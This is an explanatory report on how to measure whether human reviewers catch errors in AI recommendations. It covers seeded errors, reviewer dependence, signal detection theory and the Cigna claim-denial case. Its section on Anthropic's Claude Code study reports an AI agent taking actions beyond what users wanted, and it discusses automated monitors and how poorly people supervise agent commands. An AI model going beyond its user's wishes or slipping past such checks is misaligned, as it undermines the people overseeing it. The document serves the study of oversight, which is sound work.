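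*READY or Not* (2026) examines policies under which a company's AI agents handle some cases and people review the rest, and it shows how much can depend on the assumed success rate of human review. With an assumed rate of 80%, the highest reliability target that any usable policy met was 77.5%. With a rate of 90% and the same evidence about the AI agents, policies met targets of at least 85%, and the average share of cases that needed review fell from 76% to 53%.

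### Estimating the probabilities

The office's logs record what happened to each recommendation but not whether it was wrong. To find that out, the manager needs an audit of a random sample of all recommendations, including those that skipped review and those that reviewers approved. In SNAP, for example, state administrators draw a random sample of households every month, and state auditors re-examine the files, interview the households again and collect new information. Auditors who only reread the files would miss the same undeclared income that the original decision missed, which would make every stage look better than it is.

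| Stage | Where an estimate can come from | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | Audited errors matched with the sorting software's log | Errors that the auditors miss too |
| Looking | Log of which documents the reviewer opened, and for how long | Whether the reviewer read them |
| Recognising | A judgement that the reviewer records separately from the decision | Nearly everything, if the office keeps no such record |
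| Rejecting | Decisions compared with those recorded judgements | The same |
| Taking effect | Rejections matched with payment records | Very little |

Most offices can therefore measure the first and last stages separately, but can measure the middle three only in combination, as the catch rate. A catch rate of 41% could come from probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9, as in the example, or from 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9. With the second set, reviewers examine only half the cases but recognise nearly every error in those they examine, so a course on benefit rules would achieve little.

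Distinguishing a failure to look from a failure to recognise an error requires a record of what the reviewer checked. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) had such a record for an AI reviewer that checked another AI's drafts. The reviewer caught about a third of the errors the researchers had planted when it was allowed one lookup, and all of them when it was allowed nine. It caught every error wherever it checked, so it missed errors only because it had not looked. People may well differ, since they can read a payslip and still misunderstand it.

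Reviewers can also recognize errors without this showing much in a log of decisions. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts assessed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. The experts expressed disagreement with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs, yet they revised their own ratings about equally often, 21% and 17% of the time. Experts who spotted a planted error might have had no reason to change their own rating if it was already right, so this doesn't prove they were reluctant to act. But a log of revisions would have revealed almost nothing about what they had noticed.

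*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on the use of AI to build and test software, recommends that reviewers record a judgement before they see the machine's. If the benefits office did this, it could tell whether a reviewer who approved a wrong refusal had first reached the right answer alone. The paper also suggests comparing how often reviewers override the machine with how often the machine is wrong, which gives the manager a quick upper limit on the share of errors caught. If 5% of the recommendations shown to reviewers are wrong and reviewers reject 2% of what they see, they catch at most 40% of the errors, and fewer if any of the recommendations they rejected were right.

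Errors are rare, so precise estimates require large audits. A random audit of 400 recommendations would find about 20 wrong ones, of which reviewers would have seen 16. With so few cases, a measured catch rate of 40% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 16% to 64%. Narrowing this to five points either way would take an audit of more than 9,000 recommendations. Estimating the middle stages takes less work with seeded errors. Rausand advises starting with rough figures for every part, calculating each part's importance, and putting most of the effort into better data for the parts that matter most.

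### Adding a second reviewer

Managers often respond to missed errors by having a second person check the work. Suppose each of two reviewers misses half the errors, and either one can block a decision. If their misses are independent, a quarter of the errors get past both (0.5 × 0.5). If both miss the same errors, half get through, the same as with one reviewer.

The same arithmetic applies when one of the checkers is a machine. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) considers a researcher who identifies 80% of the hazards in a laboratory and an AI assistant that identifies 70%. Both would miss 6% of the hazards if their misses were independent, but 20% if the assistant missed everything the researcher missed.

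Two reviewers who work independently can miss the same errors because some errors are harder to catch than others. If half the errors are easy and half are hard, and each reviewer catches 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, each misses half of all errors. Both miss 1% of the easy errors and 81% of the hard ones, so 41% of all errors get through, compared with 25% if every error were equally hard to catch.

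In a parallel arrangement like this, where one success is enough, Birnbaum importance is highest for the strongest part. Suppose two independent reviewers catch 60% and 40% of errors. Raising the better reviewer's catch rate by ten percentage points raises their joint rate by six points, while the same improvement in the weaker reviewer raises it by four. This is because the better reviewer's extra catches are more likely to be errors that the other would have missed.

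### Human reliability analysis and THERP

Human reliability analysis estimates how likely people are to make errors in a technical system and what follows when they do. Simon French of Manchester Business School traces it to the 1960s, when analysts at first treated people like any other component that could fail. One of its best-known methods, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), from the nuclear industry, includes a model of dependence between two people or two tasks. In the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, Swain and Guttmann (1980) describe complete independence between a worker and a checker as "most unusual" and place each pair at one of five levels of dependence.

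In the table, k is the probability that the second reviewer would miss an error if the first had no influence. The last two columns assume that each reviewer misses half the errors.

| Dependence | Probability that the second reviewer misses what the first missed | Value when k = 0.5 | Errors that get past both, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 0.50 | 25 |
| Low | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 0.53 | 26 |
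| Moderate | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 0.57 | 29 |
| High | (1 + k) / 2 | 0.75 | 38 |
| Complete | 1 | 1.00 | 50 |

*Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) combines the five formulas into one, a + (1 − a)k, where a is the degree of dependence. The value of a is 0 for zero dependence, about 5%, 14% and 50% for the three middle levels, and 100% for complete dependence.

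Dependence between reviewers increases missed errors by a larger factor when the individual reviewers are good. If each reviewer misses 50% of errors, low dependence lets through only about 5% more errors than independence would. If each reviewer misses 1%, low dependence lets through about six times as many errors as independence would.

An analyst must judge the level of dependence. Swain and Guttmann advise assuming more dependence when two actions are close together in time and place, when they belong to the same function, and when the people involved have similar training, status and responsibilities. When in doubt, they advise choosing the higher level. They illustrate the levels with a tax return. Someone who adds a column of figures from top to bottom twice is likely to repeat a mistake, so dependence is high. Adding from bottom to top the second time makes dependence low. Redoing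 the sums a day later makes the arithmetic nearly independent, but the person will probably misread an ambiguous instruction the same way. A tax firm that receives a false but believable record of expenses depends on it completely.

In the benefits office, a second reviewer would have the same training as the first, see the same income figure from the AI, and perhaps know that a colleague had already approved the case. These conditions suggest that the two reviews would be highly dependent. If the payslip is missing from the file, both reviewers are in the same position as the tax firm.

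Whether a second reviewer is worth having depends on the level of dependence between the two reviewers. Reviewers miss about 60% of the errors they are shown. A second, equally good reviewer would raise the number of corrections from 15 a day to about 25 under zero dependence and 20 under high dependence, but would add none under complete dependence. Raising recognition to 0.7 instead would give 22 a day. The second reviewer is therefore the better choice only if the degree of dependence is below about one third, and even then the office would need almost twice as much reviewing time. There would also be more false rejections, since two people could make them.

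The evidence behind THERP's levels is too weak to settle such a choice. Swain and Guttmann chose the percentages as "interim values" that gave believable results for nuclear plants. They had tried dividing the scale into quarters, but rejected this because even low dependence then raised the joint error rate too much. They also doubted that anyone would fully solve the problem. Yang and Park note that the values had no documented technical basis and that analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades.

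Yang and Park's own estimates come from student operators who started up a simulated nuclear reactor. For eight pairs of actions, the degree of dependence ranged from about 20% to 100%, which suggests that it varies too much between tasks for standard values to be reliable. But each pair had only 12 to 16 trials, and no more than two students failed both actions. One of the 100% estimates rests on a single student who failed both. In every reported pair, at least one student failed both actions, so pairs with no dependence may be missing. The experiment also tested one person doing two tasks, and two people checking the same claim may behave differently.

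Swain and Guttmann recommend replacing the model with real data wherever they exist, and the benefits office could collect its own by having two reviewers separately judge the same known errors, as in experiments on double inspection. If each reviewer missed half of the errors, and the second missed 15 of the 20 that the first had missed, the conditional miss rate would be 0.75 and the degree of dependence would be (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 50%. Because the reviewers worked separately, this figure would include the effect of shared training and hard cases but not the influence of seeing a colleague's approval. To measure that influence too, the office would have to show the first reviewer's decision to some of the second reviewers and hide it from the others.

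## How can a perfunctory approval be told from a sound one?

The reviewers in the benefits office approve about 98% of the recommendations they see. The manager cannot tell from this rate alone whether they examine the cases or just click through them. If 98% of the recommendations were right, reviewers who examined every case and never made a mistake would also approve 98%.

The approval rate also doesn't show which recommendations the reviewers reject. Suppose that 20 recommendations out of 1,000 are wrong. A careful reviewer who rejects those 20 approves 98%. A bored reviewer who rejects 20 at random, to make the record look respectable, also approves 98% but catches only 0.4 wrong recommendations on average.

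Comparing the rejection rate with the AI's error rate shows the largest share of errors that reviewers could have caught, but not why they missed the rest. They may have examined every case and still missed errors, in which case their approvals were mistaken but not perfunctory. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), draft guidance for organisations whose staff check the output of algorithms, treats the rejection rate as a starting point for investigation.

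### Time, clicks and written reasons

Review software usually records how long each case stays open. The Dutch authority warns that there is no ideal review time, because it depends on the context. A claim from someone with a single pension may take 20 seconds to check properly, and another case may stay open for six minutes because the reviewer is on the phone.

Review time is more useful as a lower limit. The manager can go through some cases with several reviewers, see how long a careful check takes, and count the approvals that took less time than anyone needs to read the documents. An average would hide these fast approvals. If half the cases take 4 seconds and half take 140, the average is 72 seconds, the same as if every case took 72.

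Tracking time can also change how people work. Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, report that the American health insurer Cigna tracked every minute its staff doctors spent deciding whether to pay for care. One of them, Debby Day, said she kept finding errors in the files, such as a wrong name or body part. In one file, a nurse had listed a newborn's mother as the patient. Day said her managers told her to work faster. If her account is right, she was slow partly because she was reviewing the files properly.

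A log of opened documents can make aVperfunctory approval look sound, or a sound one look perfunctory. A reviewer may open a payslip without reading it, or may soundly approve a claim without opening the payslip because a letter on the first screen already answers the question. If the office announces that it checks the log, reviewers may start opening everything. The log is most useful for cases that nobody can judge without a particular document. A reviewer who approves a decision about irregular income without opening the payslips has not done the review, even if the decision is right.

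Edits are weak evidence too. A reviewer may correct the spelling of a claimant's street and leave a miscalculated wage alone. Reviewers can also leave a case unedited because they are afraid to change it. The Dutch authority describes public employment offices in Poland, where staff learned from a handbook that the system recorded every change. They rarely went against the algorithm because they feared punishment if they made a mistake. One adviser recalled a trainer's warning that the ministry would check corrections and that staff would have to explain themselves. Some of those advisers may well have examined the case and seen the error, which would put the fault at the rejecting stage.

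*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers give a written reason whether they agree or disagree with the AI, and that someone audit a sample of the agreements. If only rejections need a reason, approving is less work. But reviewers can copy the AI's explanation or reuse a stock phrase. A reason is better evidence of a sound approval if it includes a detail the reviewer could have learned only from the documents, such as a one-off holiday payment in the March payslip.

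*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that appear to preserve human control but weaken it in practice. It suggests examining the quality of overrides, how often reviewers escalate cases, reports of near misses, and whether reviewers could change outcomes. These are better evidence of sound review than a signature, but an office whose reviewers rarely reject or escalate anything will have few such records.

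### The Cigna claim denials

In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on reviews at Cigna that seemed too short to be real. Cigna's PxDx software compared the diagnosis on a claim with a list of the conditions for which the company accepted a given test or treatment. If the diagnosis was not on the list, the claim went to a company doctor, who signed the refusal to pay. According to internal documents, doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to refuse 50 claims at once.

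One doctor refused 121,000 claims in two months. At 1.2 seconds each, that took about 40 hours, whereas five minutes each would have taken about 10,000. Yet the letters patients received carried a doctor's signature and stated that the treatment was not medically necessary, just as they would have after a full review.

Cigna told ProPublica that it was incorrect to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In a later statement, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as simple code-matching software, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm", used for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures that patients had already received. It said PxDx paid the vast majority of claims automatically and that PxDx refusals made up less than 1% of all Cigna's claims.

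Patients have since sued Cigna. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), in which each side summarises its case, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It says the doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information, and the letters gave specific reasons. In March 2025 the judge dismissed the patients' claim for the denied benefits but let part of the suit continue, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). The two sides were still questioning witnesses in August 2026, when their *Joint Stipulation* (2026) proposed a timetable that ran well into 2027.

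Part of the disagreement is about what the review should have included. Regulators told ProPublica that they expect the doctor to examine the patient's records, and nobody can do that in 1.2 seconds. If the doctor only has to confirm that two codes do not match, a few seconds might be enough, and any complaint would be about the design of the review, not the doctor's diligence. Whether an approval is perfunctory depends on what the review required, so the manager of the benefits office should write down what reviewers have to examine before accusing them of skipping it.

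A perfunctory approval can also be right. The former Cigna executive who led the creation of PxDx said that it identified claims the company was entitled to refuse. In at least one case, an outside reviewer disagreed and found that a $350 vitamin D test had been necessary. The patient, a doctor who pursued several appeals, had taken the test seven months earlier. Cigna had estimated that only 5% of people would appeal against a PxDx refusal, so a low number of appeals would have been poor evidence that the refusals were sound.

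### Seeded errors

A more direct test is to plant errors among the real cases. The office takes a case with a known answer, attaches a wrong recommendation and records whether the reviewer rejects it. The office then removes the case before any payment is made. The share of these planted errors that reviewers reject is an estimate of their catch rate.

The Dutch authority compares the practice to mystery shopping and suggests repeating it regularly. It also suggests having reviewers decide some cases without the algorithm. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes the share of seeded flaws that reviewers miss as a measure of human review at companies that develop AI.

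A seeded error tests different stages of the review depending on where the office inserts it. A case placed directly in a reviewer's queue tests in one go whether the reviewer looks at it, recognises the error and rejects it. A case inserted before the sorting software also tests routing. The last stage remains untested unless someone traces the rejection to the payment program.

A reviewer who misses a seeded error may still have reviewed the case carefully, but the other traces are more useful once the right answer is known. If the reviewer approved the error after three seconds without opening the payslips, no review took place. A reviewer who spent two minutes with the right payslip on the screen more likely lacked the knowledge to spot the error.

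### Threat image projection at airports

Airports have used seeded errors for more than twenty years to test the staff who inspect X-ray images of baggage. The technology, called threat image projection, inserts a pre-recorded image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray image of a passenger's real bag. An early American project by Maguire and Dunn planned to evaluate whether the technology helped screeners of checked baggage detect explosives. According to Hofer and Schwaninger's *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (2005), a message tells screeners whether they found a projected threat, missed one, or raised an alarm when none had been projected.

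Airports usually project threats onto 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button. If the threat was a projection, the system removes it and the screener inspects the bag again. Otherwise, staff examine the bag itself. European rules require extra training for screeners whose scores fall below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores.

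Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, examined whether the scores deserve this weight. They had about 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They first calculated the reliability of the scores, which is the share of the variation between screeners that reflects real differences in performance. The rest is chance, for instance because one screener happened to get easier images than another. Reliability rose with the number of images in line with the Spearman–Brown formula:

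New reliability = k × old reliability / (1 + (k − 1) × old reliability)

On average, 125 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7. A test with 214 images is 1.71 times as long, so by the Spearman-Brown formula its reliability is 1.71 × 0.7 / (1 + 0.71 × 0.7), or 0.8. A reliability of 0.9 takes 481 images. Buser and colleagues consider 0.7 enough for comparing groups, but recommend at least 0.8 if the score has consequences for the individual. A reviewer's score on ten seeded errors depends largely on chance, so missing three is weak grounds for discipline.

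Buser and colleagues then compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who were better at finding projected threats were also better at finding real ones. A projection score one standard deviation higher raised the odds of passing a covert test by nearly half. But screeners found a larger share of the projected threats than of the real items, so a score of 90% does not mean that a screener would find 90% of real threats. Seeded errors seem more useful for identifying who performs well, or tracking whether performance is improving, than for measuring the exact share of real errors that people catch.

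The airport's data also lacked a usable false alarm rate. Without one, a screener who stopped every bag would have a perfect score. Hofer advises against relying on the share of detected threats alone, because it depends on both how well a screener distinguishes threats from harmless items and how readily they raise an alarm. The benefits office would also have to count false rejections.

### Anthropic's test of permission prompts

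Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a large test of people supervising an AI system, using deliberately seeded errors. Claude Code is a programming tool in which the company's AI model, Claude, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, it shows a permission prompt before running a command, and the user approves or rejects the command.

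Users approve 97% of these prompts. Anthropic suspects that many click by reflex, but acknowledges that most of the commands are probably routine and safe. The figure excludes commands that run without a prompt. About half of the active users of the command-line version have written a rule that lets certain commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off.

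To find out whether users would stop a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the evaluation was about. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

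Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected the planted command. An automated check, which uses an AI model to decide what to block, stopped 937 (89%) of the same commands. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and let through six that they had rejected. The check's result suggests that most of the planted commands were recognisable as dangerous.

The testers' catch rate also fell during the session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. People do not forget within a session what a dangerous command looks like, so declining attention is a plausible cause. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a similar pattern at airports, where screeners' detection of projected threats fell after ten minutes when the workload was high. However, each of Anthropic's testers saw only one planted command, so the decline comes from comparing different people.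 Those who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so the result may not carry over to people who are. People might read the prompts more carefully if a command could delete their own files. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful than usual. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most experiments on oversight use artificial tasks and indirect measures, and that researchers have only begun to study how people oversee AI in real settings.

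Anthropic had an AI model grade the harm in real user sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users could choose their mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and flagged sessions are not typical.

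Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, because it published the results to justify making the automated check the default, which lets its product work for longer without interruption. That does not make the numbers wrong, and a catch rate of 13.6% is so low that correcting for moderate flaws in the design would not make it good. But a repeat of the test by a group with no commercial interest in the result would be useful. Anthropic itself still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

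The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval before it starts work, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Reviewers may pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones, but plans and prompts also differ in content. A user can reject a safe plan because they would prefer another design, whereas a routine command to list files gives them little to object to. A fair comparison would put the same dangerous step in a plan for some users and in a single prompt for others.

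### How many seeded errors are needed

A catch rate measured on a few seeded errors is imprecise. The approximate number needed is:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

In this formula, p is the expected catch rate, m is the acceptable margin of error, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. For a catch rate of 13.6% and a margin of five percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.136 × 0.864 / 0.0025, or about 180. With 1,053 testers, Anthropic's margin was about two points.

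An audit of real decisions needs far more cases. If 1% of recommendations are wrong, an audit of 1,000 reviewed cases contains about ten errors. If the reviewers rejected one of the ten, their true catch rate could be from almost zero to about 45%. The table shows how many cases each method needs for a margin of error of five percentage points.

| Catch rate | Seeded errors needed | Reviewed cases to audit if 5% are wrong | Reviewed cases to audit if 1% are wrong |
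|---|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | 180 | 3,600 | 18,000 |
| 41% | 370 | 7,400 | 37,000 |
| 80% | 250 | 5,000 | 25,000 |

The benefits office, with a catch rate of about 41%, would need 370 seeded errors. If it added 16 a day to the 800 real cases, it would have enough after 23 working days. This would add about 19 minutes of reviewing time a day.

The formula assumes that each seeded error is separate evidence. If the office uses 370 copies of the same mistake, it will learn how often reviewers catch that mistake but little about any other. The seeded errors should therefore resemble the real ones in kind and proportion, and the office still needs a small audit to find out what those are.

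### Objections to seeded errors

Seeded errors may be too obvious. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger asked 51 screeners to rate a sample of 600 projected threats. The screeners found visible flaws, such as an item that appeared to pass through the heel of a shoe, in 24% of the images, and unrealistic situations in 26%. About a third had at least one of these problems. Screeners might learn to look for the flaws instead of weapons.

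Artificial errors can be easier for software to catch, too. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the automated check missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data but 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The two sets contained different kinds of action, so realism may not be the only reason for the gap.

If seeded errors are easier to spot than real ones, the measured catch rate overstates how many real errors reviewers catch. A low catch rate is therefore stronger evidence of poor review than a high one is of good review. Anthropic's planted commands were clearly dangerous, yet 86% of the testers approved them. The benefits office can make its seeded errors more realistic by copying mistakes from past audits and changing the personal details. Buser and colleagues also advise replacing the easiest images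 when the average score approaches 90%, because the scores then no longer distinguish good screeners from very good ones.

Another objection is that the test alerts the people it measures. People are worse at finding things that rarely occur, which is partly why airports use threat image projection to make threats appear more often. This helps security but distorts the measurement. In an office where 1% of recommendations are wrong, seeding another 2% roughly triples the number of errors that reviewers meet, which may make them more watchful. Immediate feedback adds to the effect and can also create a new risk. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may assume a bag is safe once they learn that it contains no projected threat. To measure reviewers' normal performance, an office should keep seeded errors rare and withhold feedback until the test is over. Anthropic avoided most of this problem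 by showing each tester only one seeded error.

Reviewers may also resent being tested with planted errors. The Dutch authority warns that monitoring can make them less willing to question an algorithm openly, and says an organisation can help prevent this through how it carries out and explains the monitoring. Reviewers who know that the office plants wrong recommendations might lose confidence in the AI and reject more of the right ones, so the manager should compare false rejections before and after the test starts.

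The manager could tell the reviewers that some cases will be tests, without saying which, and promise to use the results to look for faults in the screens and rules. Keeping that promise makes statistical sense. If two reviewers shared the 16 seeded errors a day, each would need about 27 working days to reach the 214 that gave airport scores a reliability of 0.8. Until then, the results would measure the office's review as a whole better than they would measure either reviewer.

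## Is the reviewer unable to tell wrong from right, or too reluctant to reject?

A reviewer who catches few errors may be unable to tell wrong recommendations from right ones. Another may notice signs of error but approve anyway because they don't seem strong enough to justify a rejection. A course on benefit rules could help the first reviewer but would do little for the second. Both can have the same catch rate, so the manager of the benefits office also needs to know how often each reviewer rejects recommendations that are right.

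### Signal detection theory

Psychologists developed signal detection theory to study how people decide whether a faint signal, such as a quiet tone, is present. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes using it to study how people detect errors in AI output.

The theory assumes that each case gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that the recommendation is wrong. Wrong recommendations produce more of this evidence on average, but there is overlap. An odd-looking payslip may belong to a correct decision, and a serious mistake may look ordinary. The reviewer therefore needs a threshold, and rejects a recommendation when the evidence exceeds it. There are four possible outcomes:

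| | Reviewer rejects | Reviewer approves |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation is wrong | Hit | Miss |
| Recommendation is right | False rejection | Correct approval |

H is the catch rate, and F is the share of right recommendations that the reviewer rejects. Sensitivity (d') and the threshold (c) follow from these two numbers:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the average evidence for wrong and for right recommendations, in standard deviations. If d' is zero, the reviewer cannot tell wrong recommendations from right ones. The threshold c is measured from the midpoint between the two averages. The reviewer is reluctant to reject when c is positive and rejects readily when it is negative.

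Suppose three trainees at the benefits office each judge 200 past cases with known answers, half of them with a wrong recommendation.

| Trainee | Catch rate | False rejection rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 20% | 1.10 | 0.29 |
| B | 30% | 5% | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| C | 30% | 20% | 0.32 | 0.68 |

For A, z(0.6) is 0.253 and z(0.2) is −0.842. The difference is about 1.10, and half the sum with its sign reversed is 0.29.

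B and C catch the same share of errors but have different faults. B tells wrong from right as well as A does, but demands more evidence before rejecting. With A's threshold, B would catch about 60% of errors and reject about 20% of right recommendations, just as A does. B needs more incentive to reject, or fewer deterrents. If C lowered the threshold enough to catch 60% of errors, C would also reject about 47% of right recommendations, so C needs better information or training.

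What reviewers see on the screen can change their threshold for rejecting a decision without reducing their ability to find errors. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found this in *Beyond Accuracy*, using five AI models as reviewers. The models judged restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the user's requirements, such as a price limit. A customer review revealing the problem was always visible. The researchers varied only the labels on the evidence and the account of how the recommending assistant had supposedly checked its work.

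The five models together caught more than 99% of the errors at every level of detail, but longer, confident accounts led some of them to reject more of the right recommendations. The most susceptible model went from rejecting 58% of right recommendations to rejecting 96%, while two models barely changed. A test that counted only caught errors would have missed these false rejections. However, the errors were easy to find, and people may react differently.

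### The best threshold

The best threshold depends on how common errors are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, give the standard formula, and Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, apply it to people who check AI drafts. In the terms of the benefits office, it is:

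β* = (share of recommendations that are right / share that are wrong) × (cost of a false rejection / cost of a miss)

Each cost is how much worse it is to make that mistake than to decide the same case correctly. The result is β*, and the reviewer should reject when the evidence is at least β* times as likely if the recommendation is wrong as if it is right. Dividing the natural logarithm of β* by d' gives the best value of c. The table shows the results for a reviewer with A's sensitivity of 1.10.

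| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Cost of a miss, relative to a false rejection | β* | Best c | Catch rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Equal | 19 | 2.68 | 2% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 10 times | 1.9 | 0.58 | 49% | 13% |
| 5% | 19 times | 1 | 0 | 71% | 29% |
| 1% | 10 times | 9.9 | 2.08 | 6% | 0.4% |

If approving a wrong recommendation and rejecting a right one were equally bad, this reviewer should approve almost everything. Right recommendations are so much more common than wrong ones that if the reviewer rejected more, most of those rejections would be mistakes. So a high approval rate can be a sensible response to weak evidence, and in that case the remedy is better evidence.

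The formula also shows that B is not necessarily too cautious. At an error rate of 5%, B's threshold would be best if a miss were about six times as bad as a false rejection, and A's if a miss were about 14 times as bad. The manager has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is before asking anyone to reject more.

The office's regular reviewers seem too reluctant to reject. Each day they reject about 16 of the 40 wrong recommendations they see. Since they approve about 98% of all 800, they can reject only a handful of the 760 right ones. If they wrongly reject two a day, their d' is about 2.55 and their c about 1.5. They distinguish wrong from right much better than the trainees did, but they demand a great deal of evidence before rejecting a recommendation. If missing an error is ten times as bad as a false rejection, their best c is about 0.25. They would then catch about 34 errors a day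 instead of 16, but would also make about 48 false rejections instead of two.

Reviewers can also adjust the threshold from case to case. Douer and Meyer show that when alerts are informative, people who receive one should need less evidence of their own than people who receive none. If the office's AI marked some recommendations as uncertain and 20% of those were wrong, the first factor in the formula would fall from 19 to 4. Reviewers should then reject those recommendations on much weaker evidence.

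### Quotas, complaints and blame

Reviewers respond to the consequences they face themselves, which may differ from the office's. Suppose the office considers a miss ten times as bad as a false rejection, but supervisors criticise reviewers for every mistaken rejection and seldom hear about misses. If a reviewer comes to regard the two mistakes as equally bad, the reviewer's best threshold rises from 0.58 to 2.68, and the catch rate falls from 49% to 2% with no change in sensitivity. The advisers in Polish employment offices who feared punishment for correcting an algorithm may have been in this position.

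Complaints can move the threshold in either direction. Most complaints are likely to concern refusals, so reviewers who want to avoid complaints would question refusals more readily than grants. The manager can check for this by calculating d' and c separately for recommendations to refuse and recommendations to grant. Figures calculated across all cases could look reasonable even if reviewers let nearly every mistaken payment through.

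An hourly target discourages reviewers from rejecting if rejecting takes longer than approving, which raises their threshold for rejection. The target also leaves them less time to read the documents, which could lower their sensitivity. A shorter rejection form would fix only the reluctance.

A manager might instead set a quota for rejections. If reviewers with a sensitivity of 1.10 had to reject 10% of the 800 reviewed cases, they would at best catch about 16 errors while wrongly rejecting about 64 correct recommendations. The quota lowers the threshold for rejecting a case but doesn't make reviewers better at choosing which cases to reject.

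### The low-prevalence effect

People miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a search experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the trials contained one, and 30% when 1% of the trials did. Targets can be even rarer in real work. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts the rate of breast cancer at three or four in every 1,000 women screened in North America.

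Most of the evidence suggests that rarity changes the threshold rather than sensitivity. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. The threshold was 1.8 standard deviations higher when targets were rare than when they appeared about half the time. Sensitivity differed by 0.13 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Radiologists and airport security officers showed no reliable difference from novices. In most of the experiments, targets appeared in 2% to 5% of trials, close to the benefits office's error rate of 5%. But smaller studies tended to report larger threshold shifts, possibly because small studies with weak results went unpublished, so the true shift may be smaller than 1.8 standard deviations.

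The same effect could have influenced the trainees' exercise, since half of its recommendations were wrong. In daily work, where only one in 20 is wrong, the trainees would probably reject less readily. The exercise is a better guide to their sensitivity than to the threshold they will use later.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a rival explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attributing most misses of rare targets to lapses of attention. They compared mind wandering in 60 people searching for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. If the finding holds for office work, many reviewers who seem reluctant to reject are not examining the case.

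The effect has proved hard to remove. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slower responses and two people searching together. Only one improved the detection of rare targets, and it worked by inserting short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, into the long periods when targets were rare. False alarms rose too, as one would expect if people had simply lowered their threshold for reporting a target.

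Combining several people's judgements may not help much either, because the effect pushes them all the same way. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports that individuals and groups missed a larger share of targets when targets were rarer. Groups usually made fewer mistakes than individuals, but not when individuals missed more than half the targets.

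Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in studies that gave people feedback after every trial on whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Reviewers at the benefits office could become more reluctant to reject if the office began telling them after each case that they were right to approve it. Feedback about misses may work better. Caruso and colleagues summarise an experiment on breast scans by Kunar and colleagues, in which exaggerated feedback about misses reversed the low-prevalence effect and made people too ready to report cancer. An office could tell reviewers about their real misses without exaggerating them.

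### The price of careful review

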